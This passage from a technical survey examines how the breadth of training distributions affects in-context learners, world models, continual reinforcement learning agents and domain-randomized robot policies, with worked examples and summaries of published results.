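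Some of this evidence compares each model's regret with its own regret at low noise. A policy that always picks at random would look perfectly robust by this measure, because it loses 0.25 points per turn in these bandits at every noise level. A policy that explores too much also has less performance to lose when the noise rises. Yang and Chen report that moderate values of $\lambda$ reduced performance only slightly in the expected environments, but very large values could stop the policy from settling on good arms.

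### New goals in a familiar room

Lee and colleagues used a search task to test an agent in new environments without changing the distribution. The agent moves around a dark 10-by-10 room and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends on a hidden goal square. They chose 80 goals at random for training and kept the other 20 for testing. The agent received a record of 100 random steps, which had earned an average reward of 1.1, and then earned an average of 61.5 in the next 100 steps. In a variant, they shuffled the effects of the five actions. Given 100 samples, the agent worked out the best policy for all 20 new shufflings.

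These results concern the number of training environments more than their breadth. The random split scattered the new goals among the old ones, so nearly every new goal was close to squares the agent had learned to reach. Holding out one corner of the room would have been a harder test.

### A searcher trained on a uniform prior

*In-Context Pure Exploration in Continuous Decision Spaces* describes in more detail how a trained policy performs on a different distribution. Its system, C-ICPE, learns to search for an unknown answer with as few measurements as possible. In the noisy binary search task, the answer is a point $\theta$ with 20 coordinates, each between −1 and 1. On each turn, the system picks a point and is told, for each coordinate, whether $\theta$ lies higher or lower, but some of these replies are wrong. The system decides when to stop and give its final guess, which counts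 as correct if it lies within 0.1 of $\theta$.

The training objective is to minimize the average number of queries while keeping the average accuracy at 90% or more:

$$\min\;\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}[\tau]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{\theta\sim p}(\text{correct})\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \delta=0.1$$

where $\tau$ is the number of queries and $p$ is the training prior. Three parts learn together. An inference network turns the history into a normal distribution over the answer, and its mean is the final guess. A critic network estimates the value of stopping now and of making another query, which carries a small cost. If accuracy during training is below 90%, this cost falls and searches become longer. An explorer chooses the next query.

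The researchers compared several explorers. One samples a point from the inference network's distribution, as in Thompson sampling. Another sometimes replaces that sample with one further from the current best guess, to check alternatives. A third is a separate network trained with TD3, a reinforcement learning method, to choose the query with the highest critic value. With 20 coordinates, all three reached about 90% accuracy under the training prior, averaging 23 to 28 queries in the noisiest setting at this tolerance. An explorer that made random queries succeeded less than 1% of the time.

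### Guarantees for a changed prior

Because a new prior only reweights the environments that a frozen system faces, the paper can put several limits on the new average accuracy $A'$. Let $M$ be the largest ratio of the deployment density to the training density. With $\chi^2$ and TV measuring the distance from the training prior to the deployment prior, as before,

$$A'\ge 1-M\delta,\qquad A'\ge 1-\delta-\sqrt{\chi^2\,\delta},\qquad A'\ge 1-\delta-\mathrm{TV}$$

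The researchers used a uniform prior for training. For deployment, they used Beta distributions, which cover a fixed interval and have two shape parameters. Beta(1, 1) is uniform, Beta(3, 3) is concentrated in the middle, and a parameter below 1 concentrates probability near one end. The table gives the accuracy each bound guarantees for a one-coordinate problem.

| Deployment prior | From the density ratio | From chi-squared | From total variation |
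|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(3, 3), middle of the range | 81% | 69% | 61% |
| Beta(0.5, 7), near one end | none | none | 18% |

The first two bounds fail for Beta(0.5, 7) because its density is infinite at the boundary. With 20 independent coordinates, they also fail for the mild shift to Beta(3, 3). The density ratio rises from 1.875 for one coordinate to about 290,000 for twenty, and the total variation bound guarantees at most 6% accuracy.

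A fourth bound depends on where the system succeeds. If average accuracy in training is 90%, then at least 80% of the training distribution must consist of environments where the success rate is 50% or more. Accuracy in deployment remains reasonable as long as most deployment environments come from that group. The paper presents this as the most faithful explanation of robustness, but applying it requires measuring success separately in different parts of the space, because a designer cannot infer where the system succeeds from the shape of the prior.

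Similar bounds apply to the number of queries. If searches are capped at 100 turns, for instance, the average length can change by at most 100 times the total variation.

### Accuracy in the middle and near the corners

The researchers tested the frozen systems on 25 combinations of Beta parameters. With the TD3 explorer, accuracy in the 20-coordinate search reached as much as 94.3% when both parameters were at least 3. It fell to 61.2% for Beta(0.5, 7), where most coordinates lie close to the same end of the range. Accuracy never fell below 83% with the two explorers that sample from the inference network's distribution.

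The system did so badly near a corner because corners are extremely rare under a uniform prior in 20 dimensions, even though the prior covers the whole space. Under Beta(0.5, 7), about 77% of values fall in the lowest tenth of the range, so a typical answer has about 15 of its 20 coordinates there. Under the uniform training prior, an answer with 15 or more coordinates in the lowest tenth appears about once in 100 billion tasks, so no training run will include one.

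The paper suggests that answers near the boundary are also harder to locate. But the task should be easier than the original one for a searcher trained on Beta(0.5, 7), because that prior gives up to 2.7 bits about each coordinate before the search starts. If 5% of replies are wrong, each query provides at most 0.71 bits per coordinate, so the prior could replace nearly four queries. The low accuracy is therefore probably due more to what the system had learned than to the task's difficulty.

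Rarity in training cannot fully explain the TD3 explorer's loss of accuracy, because the sampling explorers had the same training prior and lost much less. On average, two of the 20 coordinates in a training task fall in the lowest tenth of the range, so a network that handled each coordinate separately would have had plenty of practice near the boundary. The TD3 explorer may have learned to choose queries based on combinations of coordinates that no longer occurred at test time.

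Adding more corners to the training prior might not help, because the accuracy target covers all tasks together. If a tenth of the training tasks had answers near corners, the system could meet the 90% target by solving every other task and none of these. If corner tasks made up a quarter of training, the target would guarantee only 60% accuracy on them, about what the TD3 explorer achieved with almost no such training. A separate accuracy target for each group of tasks would prevent the system from neglecting the rare ones.

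### What learned exploration gains and loses

In another C-ICPE task, the system must find the highest value of an unknown, randomly generated curve. Random queries work reasonably well in one dimension, so the system with the TD3 explorer can be compared with one that queries at random. Under the training prior, accuracy was similar, at 92.0% with the TD3 explorer and 91.3% with random queries, but the TD3 explorer needed fewer queries on average (43.7 instead of 49.0).

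Under the changed priors, the learned explorer's accuracy ranged from 77.2% to 99.2%, and the random explorer's from 83.7% to 96.5%. Both systems had the same uniform training prior, so the prior doesn't explain the difference. The learned explorer had adapted to the usual training tasks, which saved about 11% of the queries but lowered its worst-case accuracy. A designer who wants robustness may therefore have to choose between broadening the prior and exploring in a less specialized way. A comparison of priors should use the same explorer throughout.

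### Shifts that test very little

When all the environments in a task are equally hard, almost any change of prior looks harmless. In one C-ICPE task, the system searches for a direction in 15 dimensions. Rotating the problem does not change its difficulty, so every direction is equally hard to find. For each explorer, accuracy varied by less than four percentage points across all 25 deployment priors. The problem's symmetry is enough to explain this stability, without any effect from the breadth of training.

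A shift can even make the task easier. The system also had to find the minimum of a five-dimensional Ackley function, a standard test surface with many local dips and a nearly flat outer region. With one of the sampling explorers, accuracy rose from 91.1% under the uniform prior to as much as 97.5% when the minimum was more often near the middle, where measurements are more informative. Accuracy fell when the minimum was more often near the boundary.

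A test with geological data used a more realistic change. Smooth maps were fitted to copper measurements from 17 regions of the United States, with some regions used for training and others for testing. The system located a point with nearly the highest copper concentration in at least 91% of trials. The best standard optimization method reached 73% with a similar number of samples, although it had no rule for deciding when it was accurate enough to stop. The system's accuracy also stayed at 90% or more under all 25 Beta priors. This is good evidence that the system can handle new regions. But the standard methods had no training on other regions, so we can't tell from their lower scores whether a wider or narrower choice of training regions would have been better.

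A broadly trained searcher can also be highly accurate under a concentrated prior and still use more queries than a matched one. If the true prior in the 20-coordinate search is Beta(7, 7), which keeps most answers near the middle, a matched searcher would begin with about 0.9 more bits of information per coordinate than one trained on the uniform prior. At a 5% error rate, it would therefore need roughly 1.3 fewer queries. The uniformly trained system's extra accuracy under such priors may come partly from queries that a matched searcher would not have made.

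An experiment could measure this penalty by training one searcher on Beta(7, 7) and another on the uniform prior, with the same explorer and accuracy target, and counting their queries on answers near the middle. A saving of 1.3 queries would be barely detectable. Even with three training runs and 300 test environments for each, the 95% confidence interval for the Thompson-style explorer's average number of queries ran from 21.8 to 23.5. The loss of accuracy near the corners, by contrast, was obvious.

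## What limited training does to a broad distribution

For an ideal learner, a broad prior affects performance only through the learner's beliefs. A real network also has to learn how to act in all the environments it samples, with a fixed number of weights and training steps. Its in-distribution cost therefore has two parts:

$$C=C_{\text{ideal}}+\left(e_{\text{broadened}}-e_{\text{matched}}\right)$$

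$C_{\text{ideal}}$ is the cost for learners that fit their training priors perfectly. Each $e$ is how much more regret a trained network has in the expected environments than the ideal learner for the same prior.

Broadening can increase $e$ in three ways. The sampled environments may be too few to represent the distribution, the network may be too small to learn what all the environments require, or extreme environments may dominate the loss so that training improves performance too little in ordinary ones. But $e$ can also be large under matched training, for instance when the expected environment is hard to learn in. Training on a mismatched prior can then produce a better policy than matched training, even for the environments the designer expected.

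### A wider range with the same budget

Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025), in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*, trained transformers to predict points on a line $a+bx$ from earlier noiseless points on the same line. Each network had 12 layers and trained for 500,000 steps on 64 fresh sequences per step. Training drew the inputs and both coefficients uniformly from $-s$ to $s$, with $s$ equal to 1, 5, 10 or 100. Every test drew its inputs from −1 to 1 and its coefficients from $-\sigma$ to $\sigma$. The table gives the mean squared error.

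| Training range | $\sigma=1$ | $\sigma=3$ | $\sigma=5$ | $\sigma=7$ | $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 10.36 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,494 | 2,472 | 2,318 | 2,093 |

Widening the training range from 1 to 5 cut the error at test scale 5 from 4.29 to 0.03. It raised the error at test scale 1 from 0.000009 to 0.01, which is about a thousandfold increase but small in absolute terms. On a mix of tasks from these two scales, the wider range gives a lower average error if more than about one task in 430 is at scale 5.

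The whole increase at scale 1 comes from imperfect training, not from the prior. Two noise-free points determine a line, and the scores leave out predictions made from fewer than two points. An ideal learner would therefore have no error under any of these training ranges, so $C_{\text{ideal}}$ is zero.

The squared-error loss probably explains much of it. The training outputs have a variance of $s^2/3+s^4/9$, which is 0.44 for $s=1$, 78 for $s=5$, 1,144 for $s=10$ and about 11 million for $s=100$. At test scale 1, the error of the network trained on the widest range was about 5,000 times that of always answering zero, but only 0.02% of the variance of its training outputs. For the other three networks, the figure is between 0.002% and 0.013%, so all four were fairly precise relative to the scale on which they trained. A 1% mistake on an output of 5,000 adds 2,500 to the squared error, as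 much as answering zero 2,500 times when the right answer is 1. Errors on small outputs therefore had little influence on training.

Naim and colleagues caution that the widest range also greatly increased the scale and variance of the targets, so they do not treat its failure as evidence of an architectural limit. The test sequences were also unusual for the wide ranges. Each had 41 inputs between −1 and 1. Under training on −5 to 5, a sequence of that length would fall entirely within the smaller range less than once in $10^{28}$ attempts. The networks had therefore never been trained on such a sequence, even though every test value was inside the training range. A designer could reduce this problem by first drawing a scale for each task, to keep both small and large tasks common, and by dividing each task's loss by its usual size.

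Broad training also made up for a failure to extrapolate. Least squares is exact at every test scale, while the narrowly trained transformer's error rose steeply just outside its training range. One cause is a final normalization step that limits the size of the network's outputs. But when Naim and colleagues retrained the network without that step, its error at scale 10 rose from 27 to 36, so removing the limit did not give it a general method for fitting lines.

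### Memorizing tasks or learning the method

A designer who has to collect or build environments will train repeatedly on a fixed set. Azizian and Hasan's generalization bound does not determine which method a network learns from that set.

*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues) compared transformers with two exact predictors. Each task was a linear function with eight coefficients drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the transformer received up to 16 noisy examples. Each transformer trained on 128 million sequences, all generated from the same $M$ tasks.

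The first predictor memorizes. Its prior contains only the $M$ training tasks $w_1,\dots,w_M$, and it estimates the coefficients as a weighted average of them:

$$\hat w=\sum_{i=1}^{M}p_i\,w_i,\qquad p_i\propto\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_j\left(y_j-w_i^\top x_j\right)^2\right)$$

Here $x_j$ and $y_j$ are the examples and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. This predictor has the lowest possible training loss. The other predictor is ridge regression, which uses the full normal distribution as its prior and is the best predictor for new tasks.

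With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the memorizing predictor and did badly on new tasks. With $2^{15}$ (32,768) tasks, it matched ridge regression. A memorizing predictor would still have done much worse with that many tasks, because in eight dimensions the training task nearest to a new one would typically be about one unit away, compared with about four units between two random tasks. Halving the distance to the nearest task would take about 256 times as many training tasks.

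Raventós and colleagues located the threshold by increasing the number of sequences per task. With up to $2^{14}$ tasks, more data made the transformer behave more like the memorizing predictor. With $2^{15}$ or more, it made the transformer behave more like ridge regression, even though memorizing would have given a lower training loss. So above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks because it did not fully minimize its training loss.

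The threshold depended on the network as well as the tasks. For a smaller network with four layers, it lay between $2^{11}$ and $2^{12}$ tasks. Stronger weight decay, which penalizes large weights, lowered the threshold but also made predictions worse. The threshold doubled when the number of coefficients rose from 8 to 16, and doubled again at 32, although the number of tasks needed to cover the space grows exponentially with that number.

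### Generalization that does not last

Later work found that whether a network generalizes or memorizes depends on training time as well as the number of tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, trained transformers on linear regression, classification, and estimating the mix of balls in an urn. With an intermediate number of tasks, the networks first behaved like the generalizing predictor and later like the memorizing one.

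They explain the switch as a trade-off between loss and complexity. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks, the log-odds in favour of the memorizing predictor are

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\Delta K(D)^{\beta}$$

$\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage in training loss. The second term measures how much more complex that predictor is, mainly because it has to store every task. $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are constants fitted to the networks' behaviour. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalizes. As training continues, the advantage in loss counts for more, and the network starts to memorize. Adding tasks makes the memorizing predictor more complex and usually reduces its advantage, so the switching time grows faster than the number of tasks. In linear regression, the formula predicted the transformers' outputs with a mean $R^2$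 of 0.97.

On this account, a network above Raventós and colleagues' threshold may not have trained long enough to memorize. In the urn task, Wurgaft and colleagues found that even networks trained on many urns slowly moved towards memorizing. Raventós and colleagues had quadrupled the training time of their small network and its threshold did not move, but they used a different task and could easily have missed a slow drift.

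In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) found evidence of two thresholds. Their two-layer transformer predicted sequences from $K$ Markov chains. Each chain has ten states, and the next state depends only on the current one. A chain has 90 free probabilities, so memorizing 1,000 chains means storing 90,000 numbers. The network can instead find earlier occurrences of the current state in the sequence and count which states followed them, which works for any chain.

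Below the first threshold, the network learns to memorize before this counting method forms. Between the thresholds, the counting method forms first and memorization later replaces it. Above the second threshold, the network apparently cannot store and retrieve the chains reliably, so it keeps generalizing however long it trains. The period of generalization lengthens roughly as $(K_2^*-K)^{-2}$, where $K_2^*$ is the second threshold, so halving the distance to that threshold makes the period about four times as long.

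The two accounts differ on whether enough training always brings memorization back. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula could reconcile them in practice, because the switching time can approach infinity when the two predictors give nearly the same answers. Either way, a network that handles new environments halfway through training may fail on them by the end, so a designer with a fixed set of environments should hold some out of training and test on them throughout.

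Extra capacity can also help or hurt. Feder and Urbanke needed deeper networks to approach the ideal predictor on complicated families, but Wurgaft and colleagues found that wider networks memorized more readily. A larger network may therefore need more environments before it learns a general method.

### Covering a family and sharing its structure

Training on a wide distribution can generalize to tasks outside it, but the distribution may have to cover most of the possible tasks. For Goddard and colleagues' transformers, a cone with a half-angle of 120° was wide enough, and it contains 94% of all directions in their ten-dimensional problem. When they added noise to the outputs, the required half-angle rose to about 135°, or more than 99% of directions. Few directions were left untrained, although they included those opposite the centre of the cone.

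The number of training tasks also limited generalization. Networks trained on too few tasks fitted those tasks but failed on new ones, even inside the cone. Networks trained on enough tasks from a narrow cone handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only training on many tasks from a wide cone gave good performance both inside and outside it.

Narrow training helped when a network was given only a few examples. Networks trained on cones of up to about 90° then predicted more accurately than least squares inside their cones, because they had learned roughly where the answer would be. With many examples, the network trained on the narrowest cone, 15°, did worse than least squares. Those tests had no noise, so an ideal learner would have found the exact answer from that many examples.

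Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, propose a different condition for generalization. They analyse a simplified transformer with one layer of linear attention, trained on several families of linear tasks. The model can solve new tasks in the span of these families, meaning all the combinations of their directions. For example, if one family uses only the first and second coefficients and another only the first and third, the model can also solve tasks that use all three, although no training task did. It cannot solve tasks that depend on a fourth.

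Training on tasks that span the right directions is not enough by itself for a network to generalize. In Goddard and colleagues' experiments, even a 15° cone spans all ten dimensions, yet networks trained on it failed on tasks outside it. Kwon and colleagues' training tasks are symmetric around zero, whereas tasks from a narrow cone all point roughly the same way, which a network can exploit.

Kwon and colleagues also show that diversity can speed up training. They compare a mixture of two families with a single distribution over the same span. Suppose each family has ten dimensions and shares eight of them with the other, for a total of 12. If every distribution has a total variance of 1, the single distribution gives each dimension a variance of 0.083, while the mixture gives the shared dimensions 0.1 each and the others 0.05. The model learns the shared dimensions first, then quickly learns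 the rest. In a test with a GPT-2 transformer, the loss also began to fall steeply sooner with the mixture. Adding related families can thus reduce the error from a limited training budget, which may help agents trained across many domains.

### Breadth that needs longer histories

A broadly trained network may generalize well only after a long history. *Context and Diversity Matter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) studies world models, which predict what an agent will observe after each action. It distinguishes between using the history to recognize one of the environments stored in the model's weights and using it to learn the rules of a new environment.

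The error bounds for recognition and learning suggest when each method is better. After $T$ observations, the bound for recognition contains a term proportional to $(n-1)/\sqrt{T}$, up to a limit, where $n$ is the number of training environments. In a new environment, it also contains the error of the best-matching stored environment, which more observations cannot remove. The bound for learning also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{T}$, but it depends on the environment's complexity instead of $n$. The bounds therefore favour learning when there are many simple environments and recognition when there are a few complex ones. Because these are upper bounds, they only suggest which method a network will adopt.

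One experiment varied both the number and the breadth of training environments in cart-pole, a task in which a moving cart balances a pole. The researchers randomized gravity, the length of the pole, and the masses of the cart and pole. They trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 8,000 environments, using similar amounts of data. A model trained on 8,000 environments from a narrow range performed about as well as one trained on 16 from a wide range. A model trained on 8,000 from the wide range did much better than both, but this model needed more than ten steps of history to overtake the one trained on four environments.

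Excessive training also made the model trained on four environments less accurate in new ones. An early version predicted considerably more accurately in new environments than the final version did, though less accurately in the four it was trained on.

A second experiment used mazes seen through a camera. Each training set had 320 million frames, from either 128 or 32,000 mazes, in recordings of either 10,000 or 100 frames. The table gives the quality of next-frame predictions in decibels, where an increase of 3 means about half the squared error.

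| Training set | New mazes, 1 frame of history | New mazes, 10 frames | New mazes, 10,000 frames | Seen mazes, 10,000 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 mazes, long recordings | 17.54 | 19.43 | 21.52 | 26.00 |
| 32,000 mazes, long recordings | 16.37 | 21.24 | 24.65 | 25.05 |
| 32,000 mazes, short recordings | 18.45 | 19.24 | 20.31 | 20.48 |

With long recordings, training on more mazes roughly halved the final error in new mazes but raised it by about a quarter in mazes seen in training. In new mazes, the model trained on 32,000 mazes was worse after one frame of history and better after ten. Training on 32,000 mazes with short recordings gave a worse final result in new mazes than training on 128 mazes with long recordings. A designer who adds environments by shortening the time spent in each may therefore lose the benefit.

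The length of the training histories can also limit how much history a model can use. When Wang, Chen and colleagues trained a model on 40,000 tours of simulated homes, each 2,000 frames long, its score in new homes was 24.92 after 1,000 frames but only 22.98 after 10,000. These experiments measure prediction, and a policy that explored badly might never collect the history that such a model needs.

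### When a quieter environment trains better

Even training on a narrower distribution can outperform matched training. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compared agents trained in a noisy game with agents trained in its noise-free version, then tested both in the noisy game. The effect is named after a tennis player who masters the basic strokes indoors before playing in the wind.

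They built 60 variants of simplified Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout games. To add noise, they changed the probability $p_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ after a given action to

$$\frac{|S|\,p_{ij}+\delta_{ij}}{|S|+\sum_j\delta_{ij}}$$

where $|S|$ is the number of states and each $\delta_{ij}$ is a normal random number with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.5. If negative probabilities count as zero, about one move in 25 at the lower noise level leads to a random and usually impossible position, and about one in six at the higher level.

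The agents used Q-learning or SARSA, two standard methods that keep a table of the estimated value of each action in each state. Bono and colleagues trained each agent for 1,000 episodes and averaged the results over 500 agents. In many variants of all three games, agents trained without noise scored higher in the noisy game than agents trained in it. The same happened with more meaningful changes. In two Pac-Man layouts, agents trained against randomly moving ghosts did better against teleporting ghosts than agents trained against teleporting ghosts. In other variants, agents trained and tested in the same environment did better.

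When training is short, an agent trained with the noise it will face in testing can do worse than one trained without it. Suppose one action is worth 1 point more than another, but noise gives each observed return a standard deviation of 5. After ten trials of each action, an agent that compares the averages picks the worse one 33% of the time. Without noise, one trial of each identifies the better action, and if the noise does not change which action is best, the agent trained without it has the right policy for the noisy game too. After 1,000 trials of each action, the agent trained with noise would almost never choose wrongly. But if it uses a fixed learning rate instead of averaging all its trials, recent noise keeps disturbing its estimates and more training may not help.

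Training without noise fails when noise changes the best action. The shortest path along a cliff is best for an agent that never slips, but an agent that sometimes slips should stay further from the edge, and training without slips gives it no evidence of that danger.

Bono and colleagues propose a related explanation based on exploration. They counted the state-action pairs that only one of the two agents had tried. This count was higher on average in games where the matched agent won, which suggests that clean training works best when both agents explore the same situations. But they also report positive correlations between this count and the clean-trained agent's advantage (0.43 for Pac-Man and 0.26 for Pong). By their own definitions, these correlations imply the opposite, so the explanation remains uncertain.

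The experiments show that an environment can be worth training in because it is easy to learn from, even if the policy will never be used in it. They do not show that the noise-free prior is better in principle, since an ideal learner trained on the noisy game would do at least as well in that game as one trained without noise. Curricula use the same effect by starting with easier environments and then moving to the expected ones. The agents had no memory of earlier steps, so the effect may differ in a decision sequence model, which could use its history to detect the noise.

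### Diversity while the weights keep changing

All the decision sequence models discussed so far kept their weights frozen after training. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) asked how task diversity affects an agent that keeps training as its tasks change. They built Banyan, a grid world in which an agent collects objects and combines them in the right order to make a goal object. They could vary the map, the objects and the recipe (the order and structure of the steps) separately.

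In the first experiment, the task distribution changed once. An agent trained on few maps, object sets or recipes did much worse at the start of the second distribution than at the end of the first. This drop was smaller when the first distribution was more varied, and it nearly vanished with the greatest variety.

They then trained agents on ten distributions in turn. Each distribution combined $n$ maps with $n$ recipes, so $n=16$ gave up to 256 combinations of map and full-length recipe, and $n=256$ gave up to 65,536. With $n=16$, the success rate at the end of training on each distribution rose from about 0.69 on the first to 0.94 on the tenth. With $n=256$, it was about 0.77 on the first, 0.79 on the third and 0.81 on the tenth. Beyond $n=16$, every increase in diversity lowered final success on the tenth distribution.

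The highly diverse agent kept learning. By the end of the sequence, its success on the first distribution had risen from 0.77 to 0.93, although it had not trained on that distribution again. Seth and colleagues conclude that its updates improved skills common to all the distributions but no longer adapted it to the details of each new one. Part of the difference between 0.94 and 0.81 may come from memorization, since 256 combinations are far easier to memorize than 65,536. But a general improvement should have helped as much on the tenth distribution as on the first, and success on the tenth was 12 percentage points lower. Seth and colleagues suspect that the tasks an agent meets early have a lasting effect on what it can learn later.

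The plateau persisted with larger networks, with a transformer in place of the recurrent network, and with three methods designed for continual learning, one of which replays old tasks. It also appeared in Kinetix, a set of randomly generated physics puzzles. Most of the ten-distribution results come from three training runs per setting, but the pattern was consistent across these variations.

In Banyan, the most diverse training made each change of conditions almost harmless at first, but left the agent less able to improve afterwards. This matters for a designer who trains broadly now and plans to retrain the same network when conditions change. It does not directly affect a model whose weights stay frozen in deployment.

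## Randomized simulators in robot control

Designers usually transfer robot policies from the simulator to the robot with frozen weights, so they broaden the training in advance. They most often use domain randomization, which randomly changes the simulator's physical or visual parameters between episodes. How much this reduces performance in ordinary conditions depends largely on whether the policy can identify its current environment.

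### How domain randomization works

The designer first calibrates the simulator against the real robot, then chooses which parameters to vary and a range for each. At the start of every episode, the simulator draws a set of parameters $\theta$ from the training prior $p$, and the policy acts until the episode ends. Training adjusts the policy $\pi$ to raise its average total reward:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim p}\left[\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} r_t \,\middle|\, \pi,\theta\right]\right]$$

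Randomizing simulators is an older idea than deep learning. According to Muratore and colleagues, arguably the first transfer from a simulator to a real robot came in 1995, when Nick Jakobi and others added random noise to simulated sensors and motors. Newer methods mostly vary the simulator's parameters instead.

Muratore and colleagues recommend starting by randomizing a few essential parameters, because the time needed to estimate an average over environments grows exponentially with the number of parameters. For example, the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no effect on its motion, while the length of a pendulum is crucial for balancing it.

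Some parameters also constrain each other. Static friction, which resists the start of sliding, should be at least as high as dynamic friction, which resists sliding already under way. If a simulator draws both evenly from the same range and raises the static value to match whenever it is too low, the two will be equal in half of all episodes, which the designer probably did not intend. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) avoids this by drawing the dynamic value first and then drawing the static value from the part of its range above the dynamic value.

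Redrawing the physical parameters at every step instead of every episode would make training much noisier, and a policy with memory could not use past steps to predict the next draw. These problems matter less for visual parameters such as the background, which the policy only has to ignore. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) studies models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. Redrawing the background for every frame instead of every episode raised success on the real robot by up to about 13%, and redrawing the camera position did so by 3–8%.

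### Braking on an unknown road

Suppose a car must always be able to stop within 10 m. On a road with friction $\mu$, braking slows it by at most $\mu g$, where $g$ is 9.81 m/s². Its highest safe speed is therefore

$$v=\sqrt{2\mu g\cdot 10\text{ m}}$$

The highest safe speed is 11.7 m/s on the normal road, where the friction coefficient is 0.7, but only 7.7 m/s on a road where it is 0.3. A policy that must be safe on both roads but cannot tell them apart has to drive at 7.7 m/s everywhere, about a third slower than it could on the normal road.

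However, domain randomization maximizes average reward and does not require safety in every environment. Suppose the reward is the car's speed in metres per second, minus 100 if it fails to stop in time. For a car without memory, the best speed is 11.7 m/s as long as slippery roads make up less than about 4% of training, even though the car would then reach the obstacle at 8.9 m/s on a slippery road. Above 4%, the best speed drops to 7.7 m/s on every road, so a small increase in the share of slippery roads can either change nothing or slow the car everywhere.

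A policy that can measure friction loses time only while it takes the measurement. Over one kilometre of normal road, driving at 7.7 m/s instead of 11.7 m/s takes about 45 seconds longer. If the car drives slowly for only the first 50 m, tests its brakes there and then speeds up, it loses about two seconds, not counting the time spent braking and accelerating. Training with domain randomization usually optimizes the reward over the whole episode, so a policy with memory can learn that such a test is worthwhile.

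*Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (Biedenkapp, 2026) gives a more extreme example, in which a hidden setting determines which of two actions earns a point. If both settings are equally common, every policy without memory averages half a point per turn. A policy with memory can use its first reward to choose the right action on every later turn, so it loses only half a point on average over the whole episode.

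Lee (2026) points out in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* that memory helps only if the history contains useful measurements and training teaches the policy to use them. The environment must also stay the same long enough for the policy to benefit from what it has measured. If the road surface changed every 100 m and each measurement took 50 m, a car would have to drive slowly for half the distance, and it would be in danger after every change until it detected the new surface.

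### Memory without identification

Memory can help a controller even if it never identifies its environment. In *Policy Gradient over History-Dependent Policy Classes for LQR with Domain Randomization*, Fujinami, Lee and colleagues (2026) consider a system whose state $x_t$ follows $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t$, where $u_t$ is the control and $a$ is either 1.1 or −1.1. Without control, the state's magnitude grows by 10% per step. A controller that reacts only to the current state, $u_t=kx_t$, stabilizes the system if $|a+k|<1$. This requires $k$ to be between −2.1 and −0.1 for $a=1.1$, and between 0.1 and 2.1 for $a=-1.1$, so no single value works for both.

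The controller $u_t=-0.21x_{t-1}$, which reacts to the previous state, stabilizes both systems, but not optimally. Suppose noise with variance 1 disturbs every step and the goal is to minimize the average of $x_t^2+u_t^2$. This controller's average is 6.3, while the best controller for a known $a$ achieves 1.8. Changing −0.21 to −0.45 reduces the average to 3.6, still twice the optimum. A policy that inferred the sign of $a$ from its history could approach 1.8 in a long episode.

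Finding the best policy that uses the history is generally intractable, so Fujinami and colleagues consider only linear controllers with a fixed memory length. They prove that policy gradient, a standard training method, finds the best such controller for a sample of randomized systems. The proof requires the systems to be close together, so it leaves out some wide distributions that a single controller could handle.

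### Bounds on the loss in the real world

*Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Chen, Hu et al., 2021) analyses policies that can use their whole history. It models the simulator as a set of $M$ decision processes that share states, actions and rewards but differ in how actions change the state. The real world is one of the $M$, but the designer does not know which. Training finds the policy with the highest average reward when every process is equally likely. The sim-to-real gap is this policy's regret in the real world.

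Their proof starts with a simpler policy that explores until it can eliminate the wrong processes, then acts optimally for the one that remains. Suppose this policy loses at most $C$ in every process. The trained policy has the lowest average loss across the $M$ processes, so its average is also at most $C$. Losses cannot be negative, so its loss in any single process is at most $MC$. The bound includes the factor of $M$ because the trained policy may do badly in one process if it does well in the others.

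The size of $C$ depends on how easily the policy can distinguish the processes. Let $H$ be the number of steps in the task and $D$ an upper limit on the average time needed to get from any state to any other. If for every two processes some action in some state has clearly different effects, the gap grows only as a power of $\log H$. If some processes are nearly identical, the gap is at most of order

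$$D\sqrt{M^3H\log(MH)}$$

In both cases the loss per step shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer. Without memory, the gap can grow in proportion to $H$, as it does for the car that never learns that it may speed up. Chen and colleagues also prove that for any policy there are sets of processes where the gap is at least of order $\sqrt{DMH}$, so growth with the square root of $H$ is unavoidable in general.

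These bounds describe how the gap grows, but they are too loose to predict its size. With ten processes, $D=10$ and the unknown constant left out, the square-root bound is lower than the greatest possible loss only for tasks longer than about 1.7 million steps, which is more than nine hours at 50 steps per second.

The limit on $D$ also excludes irreversible mistakes. Chen and colleagues show that without this limit, the gap can be proportional to $H$ even for a policy with memory. A car that discovers ice by crashing learns about it too late to adapt. In the braking example, the policy can adapt because it can test the brakes safely at 7.7 m/s.

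### When few simulated systems resemble the real one

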